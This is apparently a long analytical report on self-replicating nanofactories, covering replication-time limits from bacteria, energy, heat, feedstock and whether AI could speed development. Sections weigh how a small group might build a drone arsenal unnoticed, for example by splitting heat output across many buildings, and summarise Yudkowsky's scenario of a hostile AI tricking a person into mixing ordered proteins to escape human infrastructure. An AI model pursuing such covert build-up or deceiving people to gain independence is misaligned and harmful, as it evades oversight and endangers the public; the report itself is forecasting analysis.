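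Other estimates of the minimum replication time for *E. coli* range from six to eight minutes, mainly because they assume slightly different speeds. BioNumbers' *Rule of thumb for fastest theoretical replication time* states that such estimates are accurate only to within a factor of two or three. They also assume a cell whose protein is all ribosomal, with no metabolic enzymes and no membrane. At its fastest, *E. coli* takes about three times as long to replicate.

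Drexler's assembler was supposed to copy itself in 1,000 seconds, using one arm to perform a billion operations. A moderately fast *E. coli* cell also performs about a billion operations when it copies itself, if each link between two amino acids counts as one. Belliveau and colleagues estimate that this takes about 10,000 ribosomes, working simultaneously, around 5,000 seconds. Bacteria therefore support Drexler's overall copying time fairly well, but not the speed of his arm, which would have to work more than 60,000 times faster than a ribosome. Because they share the work among so many machines, bacteria look more like a nanofactory than like Drexler's assembler.

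Mehta and Kondev tried to explain the minimum replication time from the basic constants of physics. They took from earlier theory and measurements that the fastest bacteria need about 500 seconds to replicate, and asked why it doesn't take a second or a year. Their derivation has three steps.

They first work out how often a building block drifts into the right place. This depends on how runny the liquid is, and the lowest possible value follows from Planck's constant and the masses of the electron and the proton. For amino acids in a cell it gives about two billion encounters a second. Next, they ask what share of these encounters leads to a bond. The molecules have to get over an energy barrier, ΔE, and the share that succeed is e^(−ΔE / k_B T), the same expression that sets the rate of mistakes in mechanosynthesis. Finally, they divide the number of bonds in a ribosome's proteins, N, by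 the resulting rate:

T_min = N / (k_on × e^(−ΔE / k_B T))

where k_on is the number of encounters per second. With N = 7,400 and a barrier of 0.5 electronvolts, the answer is 480 seconds.

The calculated minimum time depends almost entirely on the energy barrier. At 0.4 electronvolts it is about 10 seconds, and at 1 electronvolt it is 10^11 seconds, or some 3,000 years. Mehta and Kondev estimate the barrier from how far a bond has to stretch before it breaks, and their estimate ranges from 0.4 to 1.1 electronvolts. They accept that this makes sharp predictions difficult. Their calculation is consistent with 500 seconds, but nobody could have predicted that figure from it, and it does not show that a different kind of machine would have the same limit.

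### An estimate from fruit flies and rats

In their Forethought note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar used living things to estimate how fast automated industry might eventually grow. They left out bacteria, reasoning that growth people would value needs replicators complex enough to make the machines that make all the other machines in a modern economy, and that bacteria may be too simple to do this.

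Davidson and Hadshar looked instead for the fastest-multiplying organisms with brains, which can at least respond in complicated ways to what they sense. A fruit fly at 29 °C grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. If every egg survived, two flies would become 202 in eight days, a doubling time of a little over a day. Because flies are weak and not very clever, they added rats as a more cautious case, with a doubling time of about six weeks. They concluded that days or weeks seems a reasonable upper bound on how fast robots could multiply.

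Their second method extends the learning curves of existing industries, in which costs fall as production grows. They start with a doubling time of about a year and let the number of robots grow a billionfold, to roughly as many as the Earth could power. By the end, the doubling time is a few days in the conservative version, a few hours in the middle version, and less than a second in the aggressive version. No known process could support doubling in less than a second. Because the results vary so widely, they do little to confirm the estimate from animals.

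The choice of animals is also questionable. A replicator does not need its own brain if it can take instructions from a computer, as a nanofactory would, and Davidson and Hadshar allow for this. They also concede that no one can program a fruit fly. Bacteria are a better comparison in this respect, because biologists can give them new instructions as DNA.

Flies and rats reproduce slowly largely because they have to grow up first. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle contrast Fibonacci's rabbits, which wait one period before they can breed, with a machine that starts copying itself as soon as it exists. The wait alone lengthens the rabbits' doubling time to about 1.4 periods. For the flies in the example, growing up takes seven of the eight days. A factory would also have delays, in construction and testing, but there is no reason for them to match an insect's.

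In another respect, animals grow too fast to be a fair comparison. The rat's six weeks do not include the months its grain took to grow. An economy of robots would have to supply its own materials and energy by mining, refining and building power stations.

A doubling time of "days or weeks" may still turn out to be about right, but flies and rats are weak evidence for it. Bacteria show that physics allows molecular machines to double much faster, and no animal shows that a factory could double in days or weeks, so the estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

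### Copying and building

The mathematician John von Neumann separated the ability to copy from the ability to build in his theory of self-reproducing machines. He designed the machines as patterns in a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that change state by fixed rules. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) summarizes the design. One machine, the universal constructor, builds any other machine from a description of it. A second machine copies descriptions. Von Neumann combined them into one that builds whatever the description specifies and then gives the new machine a copy of the description. Given its own description, the combined machine builds a copy of itself.

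Von Neumann's machine can reproduce because it can build anything describable on the grid, including itself. Christopher Langton later designed much simpler loops that copy themselves but cannot build whatever a designer might ask for, so fast copying does not show a general ability to build.

Cells lie between Langton's loops and von Neumann's constructor in the range of things they can build. A ribosome will build almost any protein that a genetic message specifies, and proteins build everything else in the organism, including wood, bone and shell, but not electric motors or computer chips. Binder similarly argues that nothing like algae could run an economy, because algae cannot generate electricity or carry power over long distances. Cells also aren't evidence for stiff machines in a vacuum, since all cells, like their ribosomes, rely on flexible molecules in water.

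Design is also a problem. No one designed bacteria, and an attempt to make a minimal one shows how hard it is to change even a replicator that already works. Craig Venter's team tried to remove every gene that *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium with an unusually small genome, could do without. According to *Trimming the genomic fat*, their first design, based on existing data and knowledge of molecular biology, did not produce a living cell. The team then had to disable genes throughout the genome to find out which ones mattered. Many turned out to be "quasi-essential", meaning that a cell without them survives but grows badly.

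The result, JCVI-syn3.0, has 428 fewer genes than the team's synthetic version of the full genome, and it doubles in about three hours rather than one. When the team published it, the exact function of 149 of its genes, almost a third of the total, was unknown, according to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*. For 79 of those, biologists did not know even a broad function. *E. coli* also took nearly twice as long to double after about 30 per cent of its genome was removed, according to *Bacterial genome reductions*.

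Drexler's supporters could fairly answer that an engineered machine would not have this problem, since its designers would know what every part is for. But evidence from cells cannot confirm this claim about engineering. The minimal cell at least suggests that a first design will probably fail, even when the designers start with a working example and can test thousands of variants cheaply.

### Soft machines or a lower bound

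Jones and Drexler draw opposite conclusions from the cell. Jones argues that cells are fast because their soft machinery suits the conditions, so anyone who wants to match their performance should copy their methods. Drexler argues that engineers should do at least as well as cells because they can choose their materials, whereas evolution had to work with proteins in water and could only modify what already existed.

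Drexler's side usually makes a comparison with flight. Birds proved that things heavier than air could fly, and aircraft now fly much faster than any bird, without flapping. The comparison is good, but it also supports Jones, because birds did not prove that a rigid wing with a propeller would work. People had to learn that from gliders, wind tunnels and crashes. Engineers have beaten animals at speed, strength and endurance, but they have yet to build a machine of any size that copies itself from raw materials. Drexler's lower bound assumes they will do this as well as nature does.

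Mehta and Kondev's formula gives Drexler some support. Amino acids reach the ribosome billions of times a second, but it joins only 15 or 20 of them in that time, so the reaction's energy barrier limits its speed, not delivery. Changing that barrier by a tenth of an electronvolt changes the reaction rate about fortyfold. A machine that pushes molecules together can lower the barrier, and in the reaction that CBN calculated, the barrier disappears as the chip approaches. If that held for most of the reactions in a factory, 500 seconds would not be a lower limit on its replication time. Its speed would instead be limited by how fast the arms can fetch material and how fast the factory can shed heat.

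Energy use leaves less room for improvement. The physicist Jeremy England calculated that *E. coli* gives off at most about six times as much heat as it must to copy itself, according to MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow?*. A machine that did the same job could save some of that energy, but not nearly all of it.

Drexler is probably right that physics allows replication faster than that of bacteria. Jones is right about what the evidence covers, and his point matters more for a forecast. If only soft machines work, a small group might have very fast replicators and still be unable to make a drone with them.

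### Engineered organisms

Biologists can already build something between a wild bacterium and a programmable factory. They have given *Vibrio natriegens* DNA instructions for turning sugar into alanine, an amino acid, and the bacteria reproduce on their own. They make 34 grams of alanine per litre per hour, about nine times the rate of a comparable strain of *E. coli*, according to *High-cell-density cultivation of Vibrio natriegens in a low-chloride chemically defined medium*. At that rate, a 30-cubic-metre tank would make a tonne an hour.

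Such organisms can make chemicals, drugs, fuels and some plastics. They cannot shape plastic into a rotor or wire the rotor to a battery, so their owner would still need factories. The owner would also need farms to grow the sugar the organisms feed on. A harmful microbe could itself be a weapon, but a group would need far more than that to govern a country.

Making a product also slows a cell's growth. The genes for the product compete with the cell's own genes for ribosomes, and a ribosome making the product isn't helping to make more ribosomes. A nanofactory's owner would face the same choice between making weapons and making more factory. The sensible plan would be to grow first and switch to weapons at the end. If a factory can copy itself in fifteen hours, it can also make its own weight in other goods of similar complexity in about fifteen hours, so the switch would add roughly one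 doubling time.

Bacteria don't reliably follow such a plan because they mutate. Suppose that a productive strain doubles every 30 minutes, and that a mutant which has lost the extra genes doubles every 20. In ten hours the mutant doubles thirty times and the productive strain twenty, so each original mutant cell has about a thousand times as many descendants as each original productive cell. Industrial biologists work hard to prevent this. A nanofactory that copied its instructions from a checked data file should not have the problem, which is an advantage of the hard design if anyone can build it.

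## How energy, heat and raw materials limit the growth

A nanofactory, like bacteria in a tank, could double only as fast as its supplies allowed. It would need electricity, molecules to build with and cooling, and a group that wanted a thousand tonnes of machinery would need large amounts of all three.

### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power source is the time it takes to produce as much energy as it took to make. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day. It pays back its energy in ten days. Even if labour, materials and factories cost nothing, an economy running on such panels could grow no faster than their energy allowed. If T is the payback time:

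growth rate ≤ 1/T, so doubling time ≥ T × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 T

The doubling time can be shorter than the payback time because new panels immediately help make more panels. With a payback time of ten days, the number of panels could at best double every week.

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, so energy is the strictest limit on how fast a robot economy can grow. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a fully automated economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's production costs would double in closer to two years than one.

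In June 2026 Binder, a physicist by training, published a design for a solar power system that could grow much faster. Epoch AI could think of no other public example of someone working out in detail what engineers could build with abundant AI labour. The design gives up durability. Most of the mass of today's panels protects them for 25 years outdoors, but in an economy that doubles every few weeks a panel only has to last long enough to help make its replacements. Binder's panel lasts a year. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would unroll on the ground and staple down. In a sunny place it would average 40 watts per square metre over day and night.

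The film alone generates as much energy as it took to make in a little over a day. Cables, converters and batteries lengthen that time, and so do the smelters and factories that make everything.

| Design | Energy payback, without factories | Shortest doubling time, with factories and construction delays |
|---|---|---|
| Power used on the spot, no storage | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on the spot, with storage | 4.3 days | 10 days |
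| Power sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 16 days |

Binder warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously. An AI model, Claude, helped design the system and estimated each factory's size and construction time. But the general result does not depend much on those estimates. With factories as heavy as today's, the last design in the table would still double in about a month, before counting delays.

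These designs use no molecular manufacturing, which Binder considers only at the end. Better machines would not remove the main energy and material requirements. The strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a battery can hold and largely determines how much energy it takes to make one. A power line needs a certain amount of metal to carry a given current, whoever builds it. Binder therefore expects nanotechnology that stores power overnight and sends it across a country to take weeks to double, like the other designs. If it did everything locally, the limit would be how thin the panels could be, and Binder cannot rule out a doubling time of several days. Phoenix similarly estimated in 2003 that a lightweight solar collector made by a nanofactory should take a few days to collect as much energy as was used to make it.

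Molecular manufacturing would help most in the case shown in the table's first row, where power is used on the spot. The power equipment takes 1.7 days to generate the energy used to build it, but the whole system takes nine days to double, mainly because the smelters and factories have to be built too. A nanofactory would replace most of them.

### Power for a thousand tonnes

Energy payback time limits a group only if it has to generate its own power. If the group buys electricity, the limit is how much power its grid connection can deliver.

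Assume that each kilogram of product takes 100 MJ, which is Drexler's estimate for molecular manufacturing that makes no special effort to save energy, and that the factories double once a day. The last of the 20 or so doublings from one kilogram to a thousand tonnes then adds 500 tonnes in a day:

500,000 kg × 100 MJ/kg ÷ 86,400 s ≈ 580 MW

This is roughly 600 megawatts, about what a large AI data centre uses. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for the full thousand tonnes would cost less than three million dollars, but getting half of it in one day would be difficult.

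A group willing to grow more slowly could avoid that difficulty. With a 20-megawatt connection, its factories would double in mass daily for two weeks, until they weighed about 17 tonnes. After that they could add only about 17 tonnes a day, and they would reach a thousand tonnes after about ten weeks instead of three. Most conspirators could probably accept that delay. At the doubling time of 10,000 seconds in *Nanosystems*, the last doubling to a thousand tonnes would require 5 gigawatts, the output of about five large nuclear reactors.

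The assumed 100 MJ matters a great deal. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives a very wide range of figures for the energy needed to replicate a kilogram, and Phoenix's estimate for his nanofactory lies within that range.

| Process | Energy per kilogram | Average power for the last doubling to 1,000 tonnes, in one day |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly reversible molecular mills | 0.1 MJ | 0.6 MW |
| *E. coli* growing on sugar | 48 MJ | 280 MW |
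| Drexler's figure for ordinary molecular manufacturing | 100 MJ | 580 MW |
| Phoenix's nanofactory | 500 MJ | 2.9 GW |
| First assembler design by Merkle and Freitas | 3,800 to 15,000 MJ | 22 to 87 GW |

The first row assumes that a machine can recover almost all the energy it puts into each reaction, and nobody has designed a complete factory that does this. The last row describes an early design that its inventors call very inefficient. A first working machine would probably be closer to the bottom of the table than the top. The group with 20 megawatts would need nearly ten months to make its thousand tonnes at Phoenix's figure, and six years at the lower figure for the assembler.

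Ten more doublings would bring the total to about a million tonnes. At 100 MJ per kilogram and one doubling a day, the last doubling would take roughly 600 gigawatts, somewhat more than the average load on the United States grid. The introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *China is killing the US on energy* puts the extra demand from AI over the next decade at hundreds of gigawatts, so the factory complex would need about as much power as all of that added AI demand. A group could not buy that much power unnoticed, so it would have to build its own supply.

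At 40 watts per square metre, generating 600 gigawatts takes about 15,000 square kilometres of panels, half the area of Belgium. Even at 100 grams per square metre, the panels would weigh 1.5 million tonnes, more than the factories they were powering. If the nanofactories had to make the panels at 100 MJ per kilogram, each square metre would take 10 MJ to make and almost three days to generate that much energy. The complex could then not double in a day on its own solar power. To double that fast, it would need panels and factories that together weighed no more than about 50 grams per square metre of panel, less than office paper.

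Storage and long power lines would greatly increase the material needed. To supply 600 megawatts, enough for a thousand tonnes of nanofactory, Binder's system with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre line would take about 16,500 tonnes of iron and 530 tonnes of copper. A small group would do far better to connect to an existing grid.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a nanofactory comes out as heat. Removing 600 megawatts of heat by evaporating water would take about a quarter of a tonne of water every second. Power stations do this routinely, but they usually stand beside a river or the sea.

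At a much larger scale, the planet itself has trouble losing the heat. The best-known calculation is by Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, who wanted to know how quickly runaway replicators could turn all life on Earth into copies of themselves. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. Freitas set the heat coming in equal to the heat going out:

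P_nano + P_sun = 4πR² × ε × σ × T⁴

P_nano is the heat from the replicators and P_sun is the heat from sunlight. R is the Earth's radius, ε describes how well its surface radiates, σ is a physical constant and T is the surface temperature. Choosing the highest acceptable temperature gives the most heat the replicators can release each second. Dividing the energy they need for their last doubling by this rate gives the shortest time that doubling can take.

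At 100 MJ per kilogram, replicators that warmed the Earth by no more than about 4 °C would need about 20 months to finish. If they let the surface reach the boiling point of water, the last doubling could take about 12 days. At 0.1 MJ per kilogram, it could take about 17 minutes, but Freitas knew of no design that efficient and thought early machines were unlikely to be much more efficient than enzymes. In one of his examples, replicators that copy themselves every 100 seconds reach the heat limit at a total mass of about 50 million tonnes, after which their growth slows enormously.

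A group trying to seize a country would never get near this limit. Humanity was using about 12,000 gigawatts in 1998 (Freitas, 1999, *Nanomedicine, Volume I*), so even the million-tonne complex, at 600 gigawatts, would have added only 5 per cent to the world's waste heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) describes waste heat's present contribution to global warming as negligible compared with that of carbon emissions. It also quotes a 1960s forecast that human waste heat would rival the energy arriving from the sun in less than two hundred years if energy use kept growing at the same rate. With enough power, a complex that started at 600 gigawatts and doubled daily would reach that level in 18 days.

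Heat matters to a small group mainly because it might give the group away. Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would catch every kind of runaway replicator early, because the faster ones run hotter. But monitoring might miss smaller amounts. In his example of replicators spread across the seabed, instruments could detect the warming once the replicators were giving off about 2,000 gigawatts worldwide. If they copied themselves every 1,000 seconds, they would by then weigh 20,000 tonnes, twenty times as much as the group in the worked example wants to make.

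Others raised similar objections at the time. Finney replied on a mailing list that measuring temperatures would miss some of these replicators if somebody scattered them widely before they began to grow. Peter McCluskey pointed out that an attacker doesn't have to convert all living matter to destroy it, so the destruction might spread about ten times faster than the rate in the heat calculation. The same goes for a coup, since the conspirators need only enough weapons to win.

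A nanofactory complex would be easier to find than scattered replicators because it needs a power supply and deliveries. A 600-megawatt heat source in one place would show up clearly on an infrared satellite image, but so would a data centre. If the group divided the work among 600 buildings, each would give off about a megawatt, which is normal for a hospital or a small factory. An inspector could use the heat to estimate roughly how much energy a site uses, but would learn very little about what it makes without going inside.

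### Feedstock

Carbon is easy to get. Freitas estimates in the replicator study that the air holds about 520 billion tonnes of it and coal holds 10 to 20 trillion tonnes. About 1,200 tonnes of propane, or some twenty railway tank cars, would supply a thousand tonnes of carbon. The group could also burn propane for power, and at 50 per cent efficiency it would need about 4,000 tonnes more to supply 100 MJ for every kilogram of product.

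More independent sources of carbon exist, but they are harder to use. *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory* (Freitas, 2006) mentions plant matter, organic waste and air, and notes that governments might heavily regulate or even ban some ways of supplying a nanofactory. Air contains only about 0.2 grams of carbon per cubic metre, so a factory that needed 500 tonnes a day would have to strip all the carbon dioxide from about 2.4 cubic kilometres of air daily. Turning carbon dioxide into diamond also takes about 33 MJ per kilogram of diamond before any losses, because the energy released when the carbon burned has to be put back.

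Diamondoid machines can need large amounts of elements other than carbon, which makes them harder to supply with raw materials. In his study of replicators, Freitas worked out the composition of three published designs by weight. A device for fine positioning was 58 per cent carbon, but a gas pump was only 25 per cent carbon and a gear 20 per cent, and both were more than half silicon. All three contained between 4 and 8 per cent sulphur, which is scarce in living things and in ordinary rock. Freitas calculated that this scarcity might make copying up to 41 times slower for replicators that had to forage.

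A group with money can buy raw materials instead of gathering them. Oil refineries produce sulphur as a by-product, and a thousand tonnes of machinery would need at most about 80 tonnes of it. Silicon is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust, though it must be separated from the oxygen in sand. For a group that can buy its materials, purity is a more serious limit than abundance.

The receptors in a nanofactory would pick small molecules out of a liquid. This suits carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, which all come in gases or liquids. Metals are harder to obtain, because a molecular machine cannot sort atoms that are bound in solid ore. Somebody first has to crush, melt or dissolve the rock, which takes large machines and a lot of energy. Copper miners process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. A small group would therefore have to buy refined metals or design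 its weapons to use very little of them.

### How small the industrial base could be

A nanofactory would not have to make every one of its own parts to be useful. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives a simple formula for a system that makes a fraction C of itself and gets the rest from outside:

A = 1 / (1 − C)

Here A is the factor by which the system multiplies what its owner supplies. If the system makes 90 per cent of itself, each tonne of bought parts becomes ten tonnes of factory. At 99 per cent, each tonne becomes a hundred, so a thousand-tonne factory would need only ten tonnes of bought parts. But the formula holds only if the missing parts are for sale. If the last 1 per cent were a component that only one specialist firm could make, that firm could stop the growth by refusing to supply it.

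On the 100 MJ assumption, a group that wants about a thousand tonnes of products, enough for a million one-kilogram drones, would still need a small industrial base. It would need a 20-megawatt connection for ten weeks, several dozen loads of chemicals and a good supply of cooling water. Many medium-sized companies buy this much. The group would also depend on mines, gas wells and power stations that other people own and run. Those people could cut the group off if they knew what it was doing, but a gas supplier has much less reason to ask what its customers are making than a supplier of missile parts does.

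At a million tonnes, a group would need more electricity than the United States uses, or enough solar panels to cover half of Belgium, and so would have an industrial base that everyone could see. The third premise of the argument about small groups therefore holds up reasonably well if a few thousand tonnes are enough to take power and the first machines do not waste energy as badly as the early assembler design.

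## Whether AI could develop the technology without a large research base

The claim that a small group could manage without an industrial base is about a group that already has a nanofactory and supplies it with propane bought by the tank car and 20 megawatts from the grid. Developing the first nanofactory is a separate problem that requires vacuum chambers, liquid helium, custom-made molecules and many failed experiments. Existing industry supplies all of the equipment.

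The group would need to do this research only once. If AI could shorten it to a few months in a rented laboratory, the group's dependence on other people's factories during that time would hardly matter. If the research takes ten years, automated industry will probably have spread first, and a nanofactory will give its owner much less of an advantage. How long it takes depends on how much of the work is thinking, which AI might speed up enormously, and how much is waiting for physical processes to finish.

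### The case that it is mostly thinking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made the best-known case for a very short development time. In *AGI ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he writes that a capable enough system would have little difficulty becoming independent of human infrastructure. In his example, the AI orders proteins from commercial firms and gets an unsuspecting person to mix them. The proteins assemble themselves into a crude nanofactory, which builds better machines. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence would find a plan at least as good. He was writing about hostile AI, but a group with an obedient AI could try the same route.

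Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain the choice of proteins in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

1. Ribosomes already build almost any protein to order.
2. Proteins can also make things that are not protein, such as bone and wood.
3. Proteins are weak because the forces that hold their folds together are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Evolution used them anyway, since a small change to a protein often gives another working protein.
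4. A designer could use proteins to build small tools from stronger materials, then use those tools to build better ones.
5. Evolution never did this because half an arm for placing atoms is useless to an organism, whereas a designer can plan the whole arm in advance.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developing the technology seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge", and they do not expect the testing to take very long. They call this a guess, and their book does not rely on it. Its main takeover story leaves out atomically precise manufacturing because they think a superintelligence could win without it.

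The fourth step is the weakest. Biology demonstrates the first two, but nobody has made a protein machine that does mechanosynthesis, and bone and wood are very different from a robot arm. According to the supplement, a later attempt to draw a manipulator atom by atom needed only 2,596 atoms, while Drexler's rough sketch would have needed millions. This suggests the design problem may be smaller than the sketch implied, but the drawing doesn't show how to make the arm.

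A companion page, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, accepts that even minds thinking thousands of times faster than ours would sometimes have to wait for results. But it argues that they could wait much less than we do by finding answers in old data, inventing quicker tests, running many rough tests at once, or building a device that works whichever of their ten best guesses is right.

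The page's main examples are general relativity and the Human Genome Project. Einstein found the right theory with very little data, and careful physicists could have accepted it before the eclipse measurements of 1919. The genome project finished two years early because people kept improving their methods, and they mapped most of the genome in the last two years.

Neither example fits molecular manufacturing very well. Einstein had to find an unknown law, but physicists have known the law that governs chemistry since the 1920s. The difficulty is working out what it implies for a particular set of atoms. The genome project does show how research can speed itself up, but it took thirteen years and about $2.7 billion.

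### What happened when people tried diamond

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal looked into what had become of the research. "Diamondoid bacteria" is Yudkowsky's phrase for the machines that his first nanofactory would build. The Nanofactory Collaboration had planned to have many tools assembling structures in parallel by 2023 and to be selling nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, all its listed publications were theoretical, and only one of its teams did experiments.

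That team was Moriarty's group at Nottingham. He told titotal that it began in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond but got only a few poor images. The problem was the microscope's tip, which often loses its sharp end. On silicon, an experimenter can restore the tip by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a piece of metal to repair it, then return it to the diamond. Good diamond surfaces also take a lot of work to prepare, while silicon needs little more than heating. After about a year the team switched to silicon and did much better.

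As titotal says, a theorist could easily miss this sort of problem. The calculations were about which tool would release its carbon onto diamond, but nobody could see the diamond well enough to check the results.

In the essay, titotal doubts that AI would do much to change this within a decade. An AI can learn Go from a hundred thousand games a minute, but laboratory work requires ordering parts, preparing samples and maintaining equipment, and much of it consists of finding out why the last experiment failed. titotal also doubts that proteins would help, since a flexible biological arm seems worse at holding a reactive tool than a computer-controlled probe.

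Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he now mostly says "covalently bonded" instead of "diamondoid", because the older word makes people worry that nobody knows how to build a diamond lattice. This reasonably answers the essay's points about diamond, but Drexler chose diamondoid for its stiffness. Another commenter, Muireall, had already pointed out that machines without that stiffness would probably work more like cells, in which each step succeeds only some of the time and other machinery has to repair and recycle the failures. Such machines would not necessarily be easier to design.

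### Why simulation cannot yet replace the laboratory

If a computer could predict every reaction accurately, an AI could do most of its experiments in software. The computer would have to solve the Schrödinger equation, which describes how electrons behave and in principle gives the answer to any question in chemistry.

Electrons repel one another, so the equation has to keep track of all of them together. Suppose a computer divides space into a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all. One electron needs 1,000 numbers, one for each place it might be. Two electrons need 1,000 × 1,000, because every position of one can go with every position of the other. In general:

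numbers to store = 1,000^N

where N is the number of electrons. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium and one chlorine atom, has 28. It would need 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In a later post, titotal, in *AI is not taking over material science (for now)*, says that solving the exact equation for a salt crystal on an ordinary computer would break the laws of physics.

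Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular is density functional theory (DFT), which works with the density of electrons at each point instead of following every electron, and estimates the effects this leaves out. Its computing time typically rises with the cube of the number of electrons. A more accurate method called coupled cluster is often the standard for small molecules, but its computing time rises with the seventh power. If a calculation takes one minute with either method, the same calculation with ten times as many electrons would take about 17 hours with DFT and 19 years with coupled cluster.

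A nanofactory's designer does not need to treat the whole machine this way. Cowie and colleagues at CBN used DFT only for the atoms near the reaction and a rougher, faster method for the surrounding atoms. Their calculations agreed with what happened in the microscope. So simulation is already good enough to explain some of these reactions and probably to help choose them.

Simulation is much less reliable as the only guide. The theorists' carbon-placing tool usually failed in an early simulation, but according to titotal it succeeded every time in a later, more advanced one. Surfaces are particularly hard to simulate because the energy differences between possible arrangements of their atoms can be small. CBN ran into this problem in July 2026, according to an abstract in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a page by Damian Allis, who manages the company's modelling. The researchers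 made carbon pairs by a different method, using electrons to strip hydrogen from acetylene and ethylene, partly to check that they had identified the earlier pairs correctly. Their simulated images matched the real ones, but the match depended on which version of DFT they chose, how they described the outer reaches of the electrons, and an allowance for the tilting of silicon atoms at the surface. Without real images for comparison, an AI would have found it harder to know which simulation to trust.

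Small errors in calculated energies matter because the rate of mistakes depends exponentially on energy differences. DFT often gets barriers wrong by 0.1 or 0.2 electronvolts. If a designer relied on a calculated difference of 0.54 electronvolts, enough for one mistake in a billion, and the true difference were 0.34, there would be about one mistake in 500,000, or some 2,000 faults in a billion-atom block.

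A designer can allow for errors in calculation by leaving a margin. If the calculated difference is 0.74 electronvolts, an error of 0.2 does no harm. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler similarly tried to choose designs that would work even if his estimates were somewhat off. An AI could search through far more reactions than people have and keep only those with wide margins. This is probably the best argument for doing most of the work by simulation, but a margin protects only against failures that the designer thinks to simulate. When CBN's tool removed hydrogen instead of leaving carbon, Cowie and colleagues suggested three possible causes, but did not say which was responsible: the tool bending sideways, hydrogen tunnelling across the gap, or imperfect aim.

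Machine learning speeds up simulation, and a model trained on DFT results can handle much larger structures than DFT itself. But the model tends to inherit DFT's errors, and there are few measurements of mechanosynthesis to correct them with. The forum post *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* similarly argues that most of what an AI would need to learn is specific to nanomachines, so it could not learn it from unrelated experiments.

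### Eighteen years at CBN

Research on diamondoid mechanosynthesis had moved into a company by 2023, when titotal called it "fairly dead". Allis joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008, alongside two of the field's best-known advocates. Wang, an early investor, writes in *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* that Jeremy Barton joined in 2009 as the second employee, to build the experimental programme. Wang describes the company as extremely secretive. Canadian Bank Note, which makes banknotes and passports, bought it in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies.

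In July 2019 the Canadian government put C$40 million into what it described as a C$220 million project. Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019) says that the two companies would create 469 jobs, 364 of them highly skilled. Canadian Bank Note was to provide the other C$180 million, according to BetaKit, and the project was to last five years, according to Henderson's *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification* (2019). The press release promised manufacturing on a commercial scale. But in *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills*, published by the local business paper OBJ, the company presented the spending as a way to find out whether anyone could manufacture with atomic accuracy at all.

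The first report of a carbon placement came out in May 2026, nearly seven years after the government's announcement and eighteen years after Allis joined. The paper by Barrera and colleagues that introduced the inverted microscope has 60 authors, which gives some idea of the team's size.

These results have made several of titotal's points out of date. The essay said that depositing "one measly dimer", a single pair of carbon atoms, had proved too hard, but CBN has now done it hundreds of times. The essay also called the theorists' work on tools useless for building a nanofactory until imaging improved. CBN's tool has the same basic design as theirs, although it works on silicon. But titotal correctly guessed that studying silicon as well as diamond might have produced something useful to experimenters. The objections about the pace of laboratory work have held up best.

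The theorists finished their main study of reactions in 2007, when the company had almost no staff. Much of the later work was done in the laboratory, where researchers built microscopes, synthesised tool molecules, learned to prepare the chips and worked out what each image showed. On this reading, a faster thinker in 2008 would have saved only a few years.

However, some of the laboratory time was needed only because no one had yet had the right idea. Turning the microscope upside down avoided the problem of the unpredictable tip, and a superhuman designer might have thought of that on the first day. It might also have guessed that diamond would be a bad place to start. The early years were slow partly because the company was tiny, so the pace reflects a lack of money more than the difficulty of the work.

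Epoch AI suggests a way to make such arguments more precise: choose a technology, state exactly what the AI can do, then estimate how long the work would take. It adds that if a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could develop nanotechnology in a few years, smarter ones surely could too, so nobody has to model a superintelligence to learn something. CBN allows a crude version of this. If a project takes T years, a share s of that is laboratory work that runs at its old pace, and AI makes the rest k times faster, the new time is:

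T × (s + (1 − s) / k)

The best period to use is the roughly 6.9 years from the 2019 announcement to the first carbon placement, because the company had money by then. Nobody has published how much of that time went to thinking and how much to laboratory work, so the table uses three guesses.

| Share that was laboratory work | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
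| 25% | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 50% | 3.8 years | 3.5 years |
| 75% | 5.3 years | 5.2 years |

Making the AI faster soon stops helping, because laboratory work still takes time. Faster thinking alone could repeat CBN's work in a year only if laboratory work had taken up less than 15 per cent of the original time, which seems too low for a project like this. An AI could also cut the laboratory time by choosing better experiments or running several microscopes at once, which could bring the total down to a year or so. But running more microscopes would require more equipment and either more people or robots, which somebody would have to build.

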